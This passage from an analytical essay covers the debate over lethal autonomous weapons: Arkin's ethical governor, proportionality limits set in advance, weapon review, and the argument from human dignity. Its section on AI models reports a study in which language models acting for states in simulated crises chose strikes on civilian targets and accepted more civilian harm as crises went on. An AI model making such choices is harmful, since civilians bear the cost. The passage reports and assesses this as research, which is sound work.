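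4. *Obligations.* At least one mission rule must positively require the attack, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none does, the robot holds its fire, even though the attack would be legal.
5. *Expected harm.* The software tries different weapons and release positions, estimates the casualties and damage from each, and looks for the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target.
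6. *Release.* If the remaining harm is within a preset limit, the robot may fire. Otherwise it carries on with its mission and reports the reason.

The limit on collateral damage in the last step comes from a table in which the designers ranked the military necessity of destroying a target from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Lawyers disagree about whether any such table could replace a commander's judgement of proportionality.

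The team built a prototype and ran it in a simulator with a virtual drone. In one published scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The control software proposes a strike, but the governor recognises the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks it. In another, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejects bomb positions that would damage either building and chooses one that spares both. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, but the target's level allows that much harm.

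The scenarios show that the rules can run as a program and produce the intended answers. They don't test whether a drone could tell soldiers from other mourners, because the simulation assumed accurate identification. The designers also invented the damage figures and the limits in the table. Arkin acknowledged much of this, calling the work "baby-steps" in 2014 and saying it was far from ready for use. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes another prototype, which advises operators about their responsibility before a mission.

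The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) makes a more basic objection in *Robots and respect*. He thinks the governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority, when even deciding whether a killing is murder requires understanding intention, rights and legitimacy. This seems right about ethics as a whole, but Arkin aimed only for compliance with particular rules in particular situations. A rule against bombing hospitals can save lives even if the machine doesn't understand why hospitals matter.

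People also set the drone's rules by choosing the zone, ranking the targets and deciding that it must attack convoys. The governor checks the tactical decision to strike a particular convoy, but not the more strategic decision about what to attack. Two people must approve any change to the built-in laws of war, which could stop a rogue officer. It would not stop a government that wanted to attack civilians, because the government could appoint both of them.

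### What Arkin asked for, and the replies

According to Wareham, Arkin told the May meeting that being human is "the weakest point in the kill chain", but he supported a moratorium on deployment until states had agreed on what they were regulating and had determined whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable. In his paper for the ICRC, he wrote that any later introduction should be "restricted, careful and graded", with machines working alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations. The machines would first have to obey the law better than humans do, which he thought possible "but not soon and not easily". He considered a ban premature and probably unenforceable, though he wrote that he was not averse to one.

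Sharkey called this a dream. He said that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to distinguish civilians from combatants, and that enemies would learn to trick the machines into hitting the wrong things. He also rejected the idea of one careful country using them in limited circumstances. If the weapons worked, he said, they would spread, and nobody could predict how different countries' machines would interact.

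The charge of speculation was fair in 2014, but predictions that machines would keep failing were speculative too. Israel told the meeting that it was "unfounded" to say machines could never reach certain capabilities, and progress in machine vision since then supports Israel on recognising objects. That progress is a weaker answer to Sharkey's point about deception, because an enemy can study the newer software too. Sharkey's paper for the March meeting also makes a good argument that human failure at a task doesn't show a machine would do better, because people may have failed after being asked to work in a way that doesn't suit human psychology. On that view, the lesson of the *Vincennes* might be to give crews clearer displays and better training.

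When the chair invited questions, Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, asked when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. This isn't a decisive objection to autonomous weapons in general, because a weapon can spare civilians even if its makers had other aims. Arkin pointed out that Human Rights Watch had itself argued for precision-guided munitions in cities.

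Her question is more damaging to the ethical governor. Armies buy precise weapons because they hit their targets, and fewer civilian deaths are a welcome side effect. The governor mainly prevents attacks that the robot would otherwise make, so a commander may see it mostly as a restriction. An army could buy the autonomous weapon without the governor. *Ethical Robots*, a Communications of the ACM news article about Arkin's work, says it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use his system.

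### The moral cost of a ban

Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, used the possible benefits to argue against a ban. He and Kenneth Anderson, another American law professor, had developed the argument that if autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people, a ban would lead to the deaths of civilians whom the weapons would have spared. According to Wareham, Waxman told the May meeting that a ban was unnecessary and inappropriate, and that existing law could regulate the weapons.

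Arkin would have to show that machines do better than soldiers before armies use them. Waxman's argument requires only a reasonable chance that they would do better, since a ban adopted in advance could prevent anyone from finding out. But the chance of saving lives has to be weighed against the chance that the weapons would cause more deaths, and in 2014 nobody could estimate either with much confidence.

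The United States asked the ethicists how a reduction in civilian casualties would affect their moral calculus. It also gave the example of a weapon that deactivates itself at the last moment if circumstances change after it has lost contact with its operator. Such a weapon could save lives, but it is a weak argument against a ban, because a treaty could forbid software to choose targets and still allow it to cancel attacks on targets that a human has chosen.

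Israel argued that autonomous weapons might obey the law better because they would be more predictable and unemotional. This is plausible for a simple weapon with a narrow task. But a roboticist at the ICRC's meeting had said that robots become less predictable as people give them more power to decide. A machine able to make difficult legal distinctions might therefore lose the predictability that Israel valued.

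Israel also suggested programming the weapons to wait for human instructions when a situation was unclear. Sparrow sees two problems with such proposals. Waiting for a human gives up the speed and the independence from radio links that make autonomy attractive to armies. The machine also has to recognise that a case is morally difficult before it can refer it to a human, which may take as much judgement as resolving the case. A simple rule, such as "ask if the identification is less than 99 per cent certain", would catch some errors but miss those the machine made with high confidence.

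How much moral harm a ban would do also depends on which weapons it leaves available. If remotely operated weapons would spare nearly as many civilians as autonomous ones, the ban would do little harm. It may even do none if autonomy leads to more attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that human-directed strikes kill 30 civilians per 100 strikes and autonomous strikes kill 20. If an army switches to autonomous weapons and launches 200 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 30 to 40.

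### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

Sparrow reviews the exchange between Arkin and his critics, and agrees with the critics that machines would struggle for the foreseeable future to tell lawful from unlawful targets in cities and in wars against insurgents. But he thinks the critics underestimate what machines could do against submarines, aircraft, tanks or artillery in a defined area with few civilians, where they might even identify targets better than people. Some problems would remain, such as recognising that a warship is no longer a threat because its crew is struggling to keep it afloat. He concludes that the weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, though he opposes them for reasons of human dignity.

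He rejects Arkin's claim that machines need only do better than human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot justify it by pointing out that others kill three. He suggests that the moral standard for protecting civilians from deliberate or negligent attack is perfection, and that a machine that merely beats the human average is acceptable only if the number of deaths is all that matters. He is also unpersuaded by the argument that civilians would choose the safer machine, because people who must choose between two threats they did nothing to invite have not freely consented to either.

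Sparrow is right that a good average doesn't excuse a particular unlawful attack, but his example is about one soldier's guilt, not an army's choice of equipment. Every weapon goes wrong sometimes, and the law requires feasible precautions, not perfection. If an army is going to attack a lawful target anyway, it has a strong reason to use a method that would probably kill fewer civilians. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) goes further, arguing that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Despite its limits, the Army survey lends some support to his argument.

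A different weakness in Arkin's case is that it combines soldiers' misconduct in one kind of war with machines' advantages in another. He hoped that robots would help most where fighters are most likely to break the law. The Army survey covered troops fighting insurgents among civilians, where Sparrow thinks machines would do worst. Machines would do best at sea, in the air and against armoured vehicles, where crews have fewer civilians around them to abuse in anger. The likely benefit there is fewer mistaken identifications, which would be valuable but has little to do with revenge or hatred.

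Whether autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians is an empirical question, but Horowitz wrote in 2016 that convincing evidence was difficult to gather because such weapons generally did not exist yet. A useful study would compare autonomous, remotely operated and crewed attacks on similar targets in similar surroundings, and would measure both total harm and harm per attack. The researchers would also have to know which targets the software had selected. Outsiders would find this hard to establish because many loitering munitions can attack with or without an operator's approval, and the wreckage may look the same either way.

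## The argument that the law of targeting needs human judgement

Many of the lawyers and roboticists who met in 2014 doubted that machines could ever be fairly compared with soldiers, because they thought the rules on attacks call for judgements that no software could make. After its March meeting, the ICRC wrote that software capable of such judgements was impossible with current technology and "unlikely to be possible in the foreseeable future". Some speakers found it hard to imagine that such software would ever be possible.

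### What the three rules demand

*Distinction* requires attackers to recognise not just tanks and rifles but also anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and to spare them. The term covers prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Raised hands and a white flag are the classic signs of surrender, but states have not agreed on exactly what surrender requires. A soldier lying beside a rifle may be dying or waiting to shoot, and the attacker has to infer which.

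The British military lawyer William Boothby, cited in the ICRC's background paper, thought that pilots already find it difficult to comply with the rule on surrender and that compliance would be almost impossible with autonomous weapons. In his view, using a weapon that makes compliance virtually impossible would be unlawful unless the rule is clearly irrelevant to the mission. The ICRC also asked whether anyone can surrender to a machine, since the side that accepts a surrender must protect its prisoners and treat the wounded. This objection is weaker because it also applies to bombers, which cannot take prisoners.

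Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians lose their protection from attack if they participate directly in the fighting. An act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm military operations or protected people and objects, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Suppose a man is digging beside a road at night. A sensor can detect the digging, but he may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and the law treats him as a civilian if there is doubt.

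Even the status of a building can change. A school becomes a lawful target if the enemy's use of it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the enemy leaves, the school becomes a civilian object again.

*Proportionality* requires attackers to compare expected civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. In an example from the ICRC's background paper, destroying an enemy tank that is about to fire might justify civilian casualties that would be excessive if the tank posed no immediate threat. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties.

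The rule on *precautions* also requires judgements, such as whether another weapon, time or angle of attack would endanger fewer civilians, and whether new facts mean the attack should be called off. Whether a precaution is feasible depends on what the people attacking could have done, not on the abilities of their machine. Boothby pointed out that using a weapon that cannot check targets does not excuse an army from checking them.

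### Sharkey's six requirements

Noel Sharkey gave the ICRC's meeting a list of what a fully autonomous weapon would need to do, at a minimum, to comply with the law:

1. Distinguish military from non-military people and objects.
2. Determine whether a target is legitimate.
3. Make decisions about proportionality.
4. Adapt to changing circumstances.
5. Handle unexpected actions by an enemy who is also adapting.
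6. Deal with other autonomous systems whose combat software is unknown.

He doubted that computers would meet all six in the foreseeable future. He expected sensors to improve, but said that methods for determining whether a target was legitimate were "not even in the pipeline yet". He proposed dividing the work according to what each side does better:

| Computers | Humans |
|---|---|
| Calculating | Deliberate reasoning |
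| Searching large sets of data | Perceiving patterns |
| Reacting quickly in control tasks | Thinking about their own thinking |
| Doing many routine tasks at once | Reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions |
| Carrying out multiple complex tasks | Applying varied experience to new tasks |
| Sorting data | Exercising meaningful judgement |

Under this division of labour, a computer can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but an experienced commander should decide whether the target justifies those deaths. Sharkey thought commanders also had the advantage of being able to examine their own reasons before acting.

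Many lawyers and military manuals call proportionality subjective, but Marco Sassòli thought this might only describe how commanders behave, not what the law requires. He wanted states to agree on a formula for both human operators and machines, with a list of what attackers should and should not count. He admitted that the makers of autonomous weapons might find it impossible to cover the infinite variety of real situations. But if human judgement is itself inconsistent, the difficulty of writing it down is a weak reason to prefer it.

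### A proportionality case with numbers

Part of the calculation is already routine. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe how US forces estimate collateral damage. Planners estimate how many civilians an attack would kill or injure, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the materials of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside. The estimate determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer decides whether the harm would be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, had no doubt that a machine could make the estimate. Military advantage would be harder to program because it depends on context. In their example, an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians yields more advantage early in a war than after the enemy's forces are in disarray.

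Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile headquarters, which is directing an offensive. At noon the commander launches a weapon that can search for six hours, with a limit of five expected civilian deaths. At 3 p.m. the offensive collapses and the enemy's brigades retreat in disorder. The headquarters has little left to direct, so the commander would now accept at most one civilian death, but the weapon is out of radio contact and its limit can't be lowered.

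At 4 p.m. it finds the headquarters' vehicles beside a block of flats. It estimates that there are 12 people in the nearest flats and three in the street, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of being killed:

(12 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.2) = 3 expected deaths

Three is below five, so the weapon attacks. Its calculation is correct, but the limit has been out of date for an hour. Its sensors cannot detect this, because the vehicles look the same as they did at noon.

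The weapon would handle a change in the number of civilians better. If a bus with 20 passengers stopped beside the vehicles and each passenger also had a 20 per cent chance of dying, the estimate would rise from three to seven and the weapon would not fire.

Sassòli thought military advantage, rather than the risk to civilians, was the greatest difficulty in applying proportionality, because the advantage changes constantly with the commander's plans and with what both armies do. He concluded that unless the expected effects on civilians were negligible, even a perfectly programmed machine would need constant updates. He called this the most serious legal argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for long periods.

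It is less clear that the argument favours humans over machines. A pilot who lost radio contact at noon would not know about the collapse either. The pilot might notice columns of retreating vehicles and wonder whether the target still mattered, but this advantage is not dependable. The strike goes wrong mainly because four hours pass without news from headquarters.

The strike is not necessarily illegal either, because the law judges a decision by the information reasonably available at the time. Boothby made this argument about cruise missiles, since a target's surroundings can change during a long flight. The ICRC replied that an autonomous weapon may search for much longer, so its user can foresee at launch that circumstances will probably change. On that view, the commander's mistake was to launch a weapon with a fixed limit and six hours of fuel into a battle that was changing by the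 hour.

### Setting the limits in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that humans would still make all the judgements the law requires, but earlier. Designers or operators would set numerical limits on the harm acceptable for each kind of target. The commander would then decide whether those limits suit the battle. If the weapon calculated that an attack would cause more harm than the limit allows, it would break off or request instructions. Arkin's ethical governor, with its table of permitted damage, is a crude version of this.

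They suggest that a limit of one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank did not justify even one death, the commander could decide not to use the weapon. Operators could change the limit on more advanced weapons by radio, or the weapons could raise it themselves when they detected a concentration of tanks or a tank heading for the front.

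They would treat doubt about identity in the same way. A sensor reading that suggests a person is the size of a child would lower the estimated probability that the person is a fighter, and a reading that suggests the person is firing a weapon would raise it. The autonomous weapon would attack only if the probability exceeded a preset threshold, which should match the point at which a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate.

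Applied to the headquarters, the possible safeguards work as follows:

| Safeguard | At 1 p.m., when three deaths would be acceptable | At 4 p.m., when three would be excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of five | Attacks | Attacks |
| The commander lowers the limit to one by radio at 3 p.m. | Attacks | Holds fire, if the message arrives |
| Limit of one from the start | Holds fire | Holds fire |
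| Limit of five, which expires after two hours | Attacks | Holds fire |

So the reply works, but its measures have drawbacks. Updates need a radio link, a cautious limit prevents some lawful attacks, and a two-hour expiry time gives up four of the weapon's six hours. Even with that expiry time, the weapon could have made the same mistake at 1.30 p.m. if the offensive had collapsed at 1.15. And if the headquarters staff had surrendered, attacking them would be unlawful even with no civilians nearby, so no limit on civilian deaths would prevent that unlawful attack.

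Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that the law holds both people and machines to a standard of reasonableness, not perfection. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the attack causes 15, it is still lawful as long as five would not have been excessive. A post about the May meeting on the legal blog Just Security takes this further. Its author, who had ties to the Australian government but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines an army that has already decided to kill a lawful target and is waiting for civilians to move away. A drone operator could watch and fire when the area is clear, or a machine could apply the same test, perhaps with a much smaller explosive charge. The author sees no obvious legal difference between the two and thinks lawyers should care more about the danger to civilians than about the process.

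No rule explicitly requires a human to weigh the harm at the moment of attack. The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sassòli takes this to mean human beings, but thinks they can be far away and act long beforehand, provided they set the conditions for attack and the weapon has the information it needs to apply them.

However, the law judges the attacker's thinking to some extent, as well as the attack. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, so some person must have been in a position to form an expectation. In the Just Security example, people have chosen the individual and can describe the conditions for firing quite precisely. By contrast, a commander who sends a weapon to search a whole province for headquarters is making one judgement about dozens of possible attacks, in places nobody has looked at. Schmitt and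 Thurnher concede much of this, writing that the longer the time since the last human programming, the less reasonable it generally becomes to use the weapon.

### Outside the desert and the open sea

The two sides disagreed less about simple settings than their rhetoric suggested. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or be launched from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. They compare it with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which were lawful against troops in open desert but unlawful against cities. But they say a weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction.

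For the time being, Sassòli wanted to limit autonomous weapons to intense conflicts against openly declared enemy forces, where no proportionality assessment was necessary. Even there, the weapon would have to detect surrender. Other participants in the ICRC's meeting doubted that anyone could enforce such limits, particularly against armed groups.

In a city, each attack may depend on several uncertain judgements. Darren Ansell, a specialist in autonomous systems at the University of Central Lancashire, told the meeting that a robot combines classifications into "beliefs" about what is happening, and that uncertainty in the data carries over into these beliefs. Suppose a weapon is 90 per cent sure that a man is holding a rifle, 90 per cent sure that he is not a police officer, and 90 per cent sure that he is not surrendering. If the errors are independent, it can be only about 73 per cent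 sure of all three. Requiring 95 per cent certainty would prevent many unlawful attacks, but the weapon might rarely fire.

The acceptable level of doubt also varies. Schmitt and Thurnher would tolerate more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quieter area, and a street can change from one to the other within an hour. They also acknowledge that information about residents' daily habits goes out of date. A limit on civilian deaths can be cautious for one attack but not for a campaign. If 40 weapons are each allowed one civilian death per tank, they could kill 40 civilians in a town without any of them exceeding its limit.

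The rule on precautions may restrict autonomous weapons more than any threshold does. Schmitt and Thurnher say that an army may use one only if no other readily available system, such as a remotely piloted drone, could achieve the same military result with less harm to civilians. They count this as an argument against a ban, since the law already prohibits the worst uses.

This protection depends on how well the commander compares the two systems. The commander has to know how often the autonomous weapon fails in similar surroundings, which requires testing.

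### Why testing and legal review are difficult

In 2014 the ICRC knew of only nine states with formal procedures for the reviews of new weapons that Article 36 requires. Reviewers must consider how a weapon will perform in its normal or expected use, but they do not have to foresee every misuse. If the weapon is lawful only in some circumstances, the instructions for its use must include those limits. The ICRC thought the permitted uses might sometimes be so narrow or complicated that a state should prohibit the weapon altogether.

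Reviewers can measure an ordinary bomb's accuracy and blast. An autonomous weapon's behaviour also depends on what it encounters, and there are far too many possible situations to test. Ansell noted that all safety-critical aircraft software then in use was entirely predictable, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. Many of the better methods for classification and planning were not, and some used random processes. Regulators had no way to certify them for functions such as releasing weapons.

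Even under ideal conditions, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes an unlawful attack in fewer than one case in a thousand. The result would apply only to situations like those in the trials, so a weapon that passed in the desert might fail in a market.

Sharkey's warning that enemies would learn to trick the machines also applies to testing, because enemies will look for situations that testers missed. If a weapon's software allows more civilian deaths when it detects a group of tanks, for example, an enemy could park inflatable tanks near a hospital. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries to deceive human attackers, and nobody calls the attackers' weapons unlawful for that reason. This is a fair reply to the claim that deception makes a weapon illegal, but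 it doesn't help testers much, because a trick that works against one weapon may work against every copy until someone changes the software.

One speaker at the ICRC's meeting argued that a weapon is unlawful unless its user can guarantee compliance in all circumstances, a standard that probably no weapon could meet. Schmitt and Thurnher's standard of reasonableness is more realistic, but they think a weapons review covers only whether a weapon is lawful for its intended use. They exclude proportionality because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. That makes sense for a rifle. But if a weapon contains preset limits on civilian deaths, part of the proportionality judgement is built into it, and a review that ignored those limits would miss what most needs checking.

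The post on Just Security has a better starting point, which is that Article 36 covers new "means or methods" of warfare, and what is new about these weapons is how they select and engage targets. Schmitt and Thurnher recommend that countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States, review methods too, but say that lawyers disagree on whether these countries have to.

They agree that a significant modification to a weapon calls for another review, but when a weapon learns during use, it is hard to say when its behaviour has changed enough to require one. Sassòli also worried that once a state has spent a great deal on a weapon, vested interests will make it almost impossible to declare it unlawful. He proposed reviewing the weapon continually during development. The US policy partly does this by requiring a review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before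 fielding.

### AI models on law-of-war questions

The ICRC made its forecast before large language models existed. Researchers have since tested these general-purpose AI systems, which read and write text, on military decisions, with mixed results.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for countries in 90 simulated crises. All three models chose some civilian targets, in breach of the principle of distinction. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, with the average casualty score of their strikes rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall tested off-the-shelf models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

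Newer models did better on a more direct test of the law. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, gave nine models 136 written scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model recommended a course of action. Military law experts had turned the legal rules into checklists, and three AI judges used them to score the answers. The results varied enormously with the size of the model:

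| Models | Share of recommendations that complied with the law |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent, followed by attacks on protected sites, at 27 per cent. The leading models mostly made subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several objectives. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Models that identified more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice a rule rather than a choice to break it.

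The scores are only a rough measure of legal skill. The three judges were among the nine models tested, and the experts' checklists made the judging more mechanical than a real legal dispute. The study was not designed to compare the models with officers, so it cannot show whether a competent human would score above or below 92 per cent. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found overall accuracy of only 34 to 58 per cent when models reasoned about human rights law, a neighbouring field. Performance on one kind of legal question is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

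Still, the 2014 forecast underestimated how well software would handle legal reasoning. Software can now read an unfamiliar military situation, identify the rules that apply and usually recommend a lawful action. Several abilities that Sharkey's table assigned to humans, such as applying varied experience to new tasks, are no longer unique to them. Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

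The forecast is more accurate for weapons. A written scenario supplies facts that a weapon would have to establish from its sensors. Even with those facts, the best model's recommendations broke the law in 8 per cent of cases, which would mean many unlawful attacks in a long war. The models that performed well also run in data centres. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for hardware near the front, and these models took about 30 seconds to reach a decision. Compressing them to save memory and time reduced their compliance to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, and they still met a five-second deadline in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

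Small models will probably improve, and a weapon could connect to a large one by radio. But a commander could use the same link to update the weapon's limits or call off the attack. Without a link, even a weapon whose model had flawless legal reasoning could have bombed the headquarters at 4 p.m., because it would not have received the news that the offensive had collapsed.

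## Human dignity and responsibility for killing by machine

Many critics in 2014 would have wanted to ban autonomous weapons even if the weapons obeyed the laws of war perfectly, never mistaking a civilian for a fighter and always recognising a surrender. They thought that letting a machine determine who dies degrades the person it kills, even if that person is a lawful target. They also thought that someone must be answerable for every death in war, and that there might be nobody to answer for deaths caused by these weapons.

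### The argument from dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, argued from dignity at the ICRC's meeting in March. He began with the difference between what the law permits and what is right. The law allows soldiers to kill an enemy who is asleep in camp, far behind the front. It doesn't follow that they should, and if the attack can succeed without that death, Asaro thinks it is better to spare the man. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

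1. Taking a life, even an enemy soldier's, needs a justification that fits the particular case, and a legal permission is not enough.
2. Only a moral agent can judge whether such a justification exists. The agent has to grasp what a life is worth, weigh it against things of a quite different kind, and be able to hold back.
3. A machine is not a moral agent. It can check whether a person fits its rules for a lawful target, but not whether those rules are a good enough reason to kill that person.
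4. Any killing that a machine does without meaningful human control is therefore arbitrary, even if it is lawful.

In a 2016 essay, Christof Heyns wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a human, and that a human should "decide afresh" each time. Yet in his 2013 report to the UN, he had written that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might be an obligation to use them. These positions conflict whenever requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths.

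The third premise looks different now that software can produce sensible reasons for sparing someone. Asaro said that moral reasoning was impossible for algorithms, but a language model can at least imitate much of it. He also required that the agent be able to take responsibility for the choice, however, and writing out reasons for mercy does not meet that requirement. Programmers could also instruct a weapon to spare anyone asleep. This would save lives, but the programmers would be the ones deciding to show mercy, in advance and for everyone alike.

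One objection to the second premise is that soldiers rarely do what it describes. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that people in a firefight have little time to contemplate the value of life and mostly want to survive. He also cites a drone pilot who compared killing people to "squashing an ant". Asaro can reply that the capacity to hold back is what matters, and that even a callous pilot has it. But that capacity does little for a victim whose killer never considered using it. It matters more for the sleeping soldier, because a sniper with time to look might decide not to shoot, whereas a weapon that identified targets by their uniforms would fire.

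The philosopher Linda Eggert made a different argument in 2022, which Heller also discusses. The law permits soldiers to do some things that are morally wrong, partly because doing the right thing in war is so difficult for them. Machines don't face that difficulty, so she thinks the same leniency isn't justified for them. If she is right, it would not be enough for machines to follow the present law perfectly. But this is mainly a reason to give them stricter rules. A weapon has no life of its own to protect, so it could wait for proof that a person was dangerous, as Arkin also hoped.

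### The dispute over the Martens Clause

Campaigners sought support for the moral argument in the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and the public conscience. Asaro noted that the people who wrote the modern rules on attacks had not imagined an algorithm making the decision. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* invokes the clause, arguing that a machine cannot understand the value of human life. Thomas Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, also called the clause relevant and connected the principle of humanity with human control.

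Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who gave the talk on the clause at the May meeting, denied that it prohibited autonomous weapons, as did Matthew Waxman and the US delegation. Melzer also argued that the weapons would not change the existing rules on the use of force, according to a reply from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2014), a group of academics critical of the weapons whose members spoke in Geneva. Bonnie Docherty, who delivered Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014), objected that other legal experts disagreed with those on the panel.

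Participants in the ICRC's March meeting had already disagreed about what the clause does. Some thought that a state reviewing a new weapon must check it against the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Others thought it was only a reminder that other international norms still apply when no treaty covers a new technology, not a separate test. On that narrower reading, the clause adds little here, because everyone agreed that the ordinary rules on attacks covered autonomous weapons.

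The sceptics had the better case about the law as it stood. States had no agreed method for finding out what the public conscience dictates, and a delegation could hardly accept that a vague phrase had already settled the question it had come to Geneva to discuss. Asaro used the clause more modestly, as a source for new law, and said that whether most people feel it is wrong to be killed by a machine is an empirical question.

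Asaro also offered the rule against "superfluous injury" as a precedent. People felt that certain wounds were cruel and militarily pointless before lawyers named them and turned that feeling into a rule. He thought lawyers could do the same by writing a requirement of human control. This seems a sensible way to use the clause, but it means accepting that the prohibition does not exist until states agree to it.

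### The last chance to reconsider

In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the American international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell proposed requiring a human being to make the final decision to kill, at or very near the time of the lethal impact. She argued that even a president or soldier with a legal right to kill is making a moral judgement, and that in rare cases conscience may require a person to defy the law. In her view, even a computer with a conscience could not replace the human, because nobody could hold it accountable.

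She thinks that someone who programmed a computer months or years before an attack has no meaningful involvement in it, so Schmitt and Thurnher's answer, that people make the necessary judgements when they program the weapon, misses her point. She would let negotiators set the permitted interval, which could vary with the target. Her rule covers offensive weapons. She would allow more automation in defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, if they operate over a state's own territory or the high seas.

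Duncan MacIntosh (2014) replied to her directly in a paper defending autonomous weapons. MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, compares O'Connell's last moment to the final telephone call to a governor who can stay an execution. It might seem that such a call could only do good. He describes several situations in which he thinks a commander should rule it out in advance:

- *Clear planning.* The commander understands the situation best before the attack and expects confusion or temptation later.
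- *Deterrence.* A threat works only if the enemy believes that nobody will call off the weapon.
- *Security.* A weapon that its owner can recall by radio is also one that an enemy might hack.
- *Protecting the killer.* Some people must die to save many others, and a person who killed them would suffer lasting trauma or become more likely to do evil.
- *Sharing the guilt.* Members of a firing squad do not know who fired the fatal shot. Drone operators who could track and recall their own weapons might each pull back on finding that theirs would be the fatal one.

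MacIntosh accepts that new facts can make it obligatory to reconsider, for example if many more people would die than the commander had expected. He also accepts that people sometimes learn how terrible an act is only as they are about to do it, though he thinks they could often learn this afterwards from witnesses or film of the attack. When it is appropriate to reconsider, he thinks reaching the right answer matters more than whether a human or a robot does the reconsidering.

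His example of a bullet, which nobody can stop just before it hits the body, barely weakens O'Connell's rule. A rifleman decides to fire a fraction of a second before impact, which is surely "very near" it. The security argument is more serious, since a commander may have to choose between a weapon that an enemy could take over and one that nobody can stop.

The larger difficulty is that MacIntosh openly assumes a commander who is rational, has morally acceptable goals and has already weighed the likely consequences. Such a commander loses little by giving up the chance to reconsider. But that chance is most valuable when the original decision was careless or wicked, and an army cannot write its rules as if it never makes such decisions. One of MacIntosh's own examples is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where horror at the immediate deaths might have stopped people from saving more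 lives in the long run. People still dispute whether that decision was right, so it is an odd example to use in arguing that nobody should have been able to reconsider.

MacIntosh also makes the bolder claim that machines following rules perfectly would perfect the rule of law, because the rule of law means applying principles impartially and people are biased and weak-willed. His own comparison with the governor suggests that following rules perfectly is not enough. Governors can stay executions because a fair trial under good rules may still produce a sentence that no one should carry out.

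He then considers dignity itself. If Islamic State fighters were about to overrun your village and your only defence was an automatic sentry gun, he expects you would switch it on and be right to. He also thinks some people would rather die by machine, because a human killer who could take pity but refuses to adds anguish, whereas death by machine might resemble death in a natural disaster. And if you were dying of thirst in a desert, you would accept water from a drone even though no human had chosen you to receive it.

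The village example shows that other considerations can outweigh dignity, at least in an emergency, but not that the machine does no wrong. MacIntosh recognises this when he says that even an inherently bad thing may be the lesser evil. The water example is weak because people need little justification for giving someone water but a very good one for killing. Asaro's argument is about who can judge the justification for killing.

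### Respect as a matter of convention

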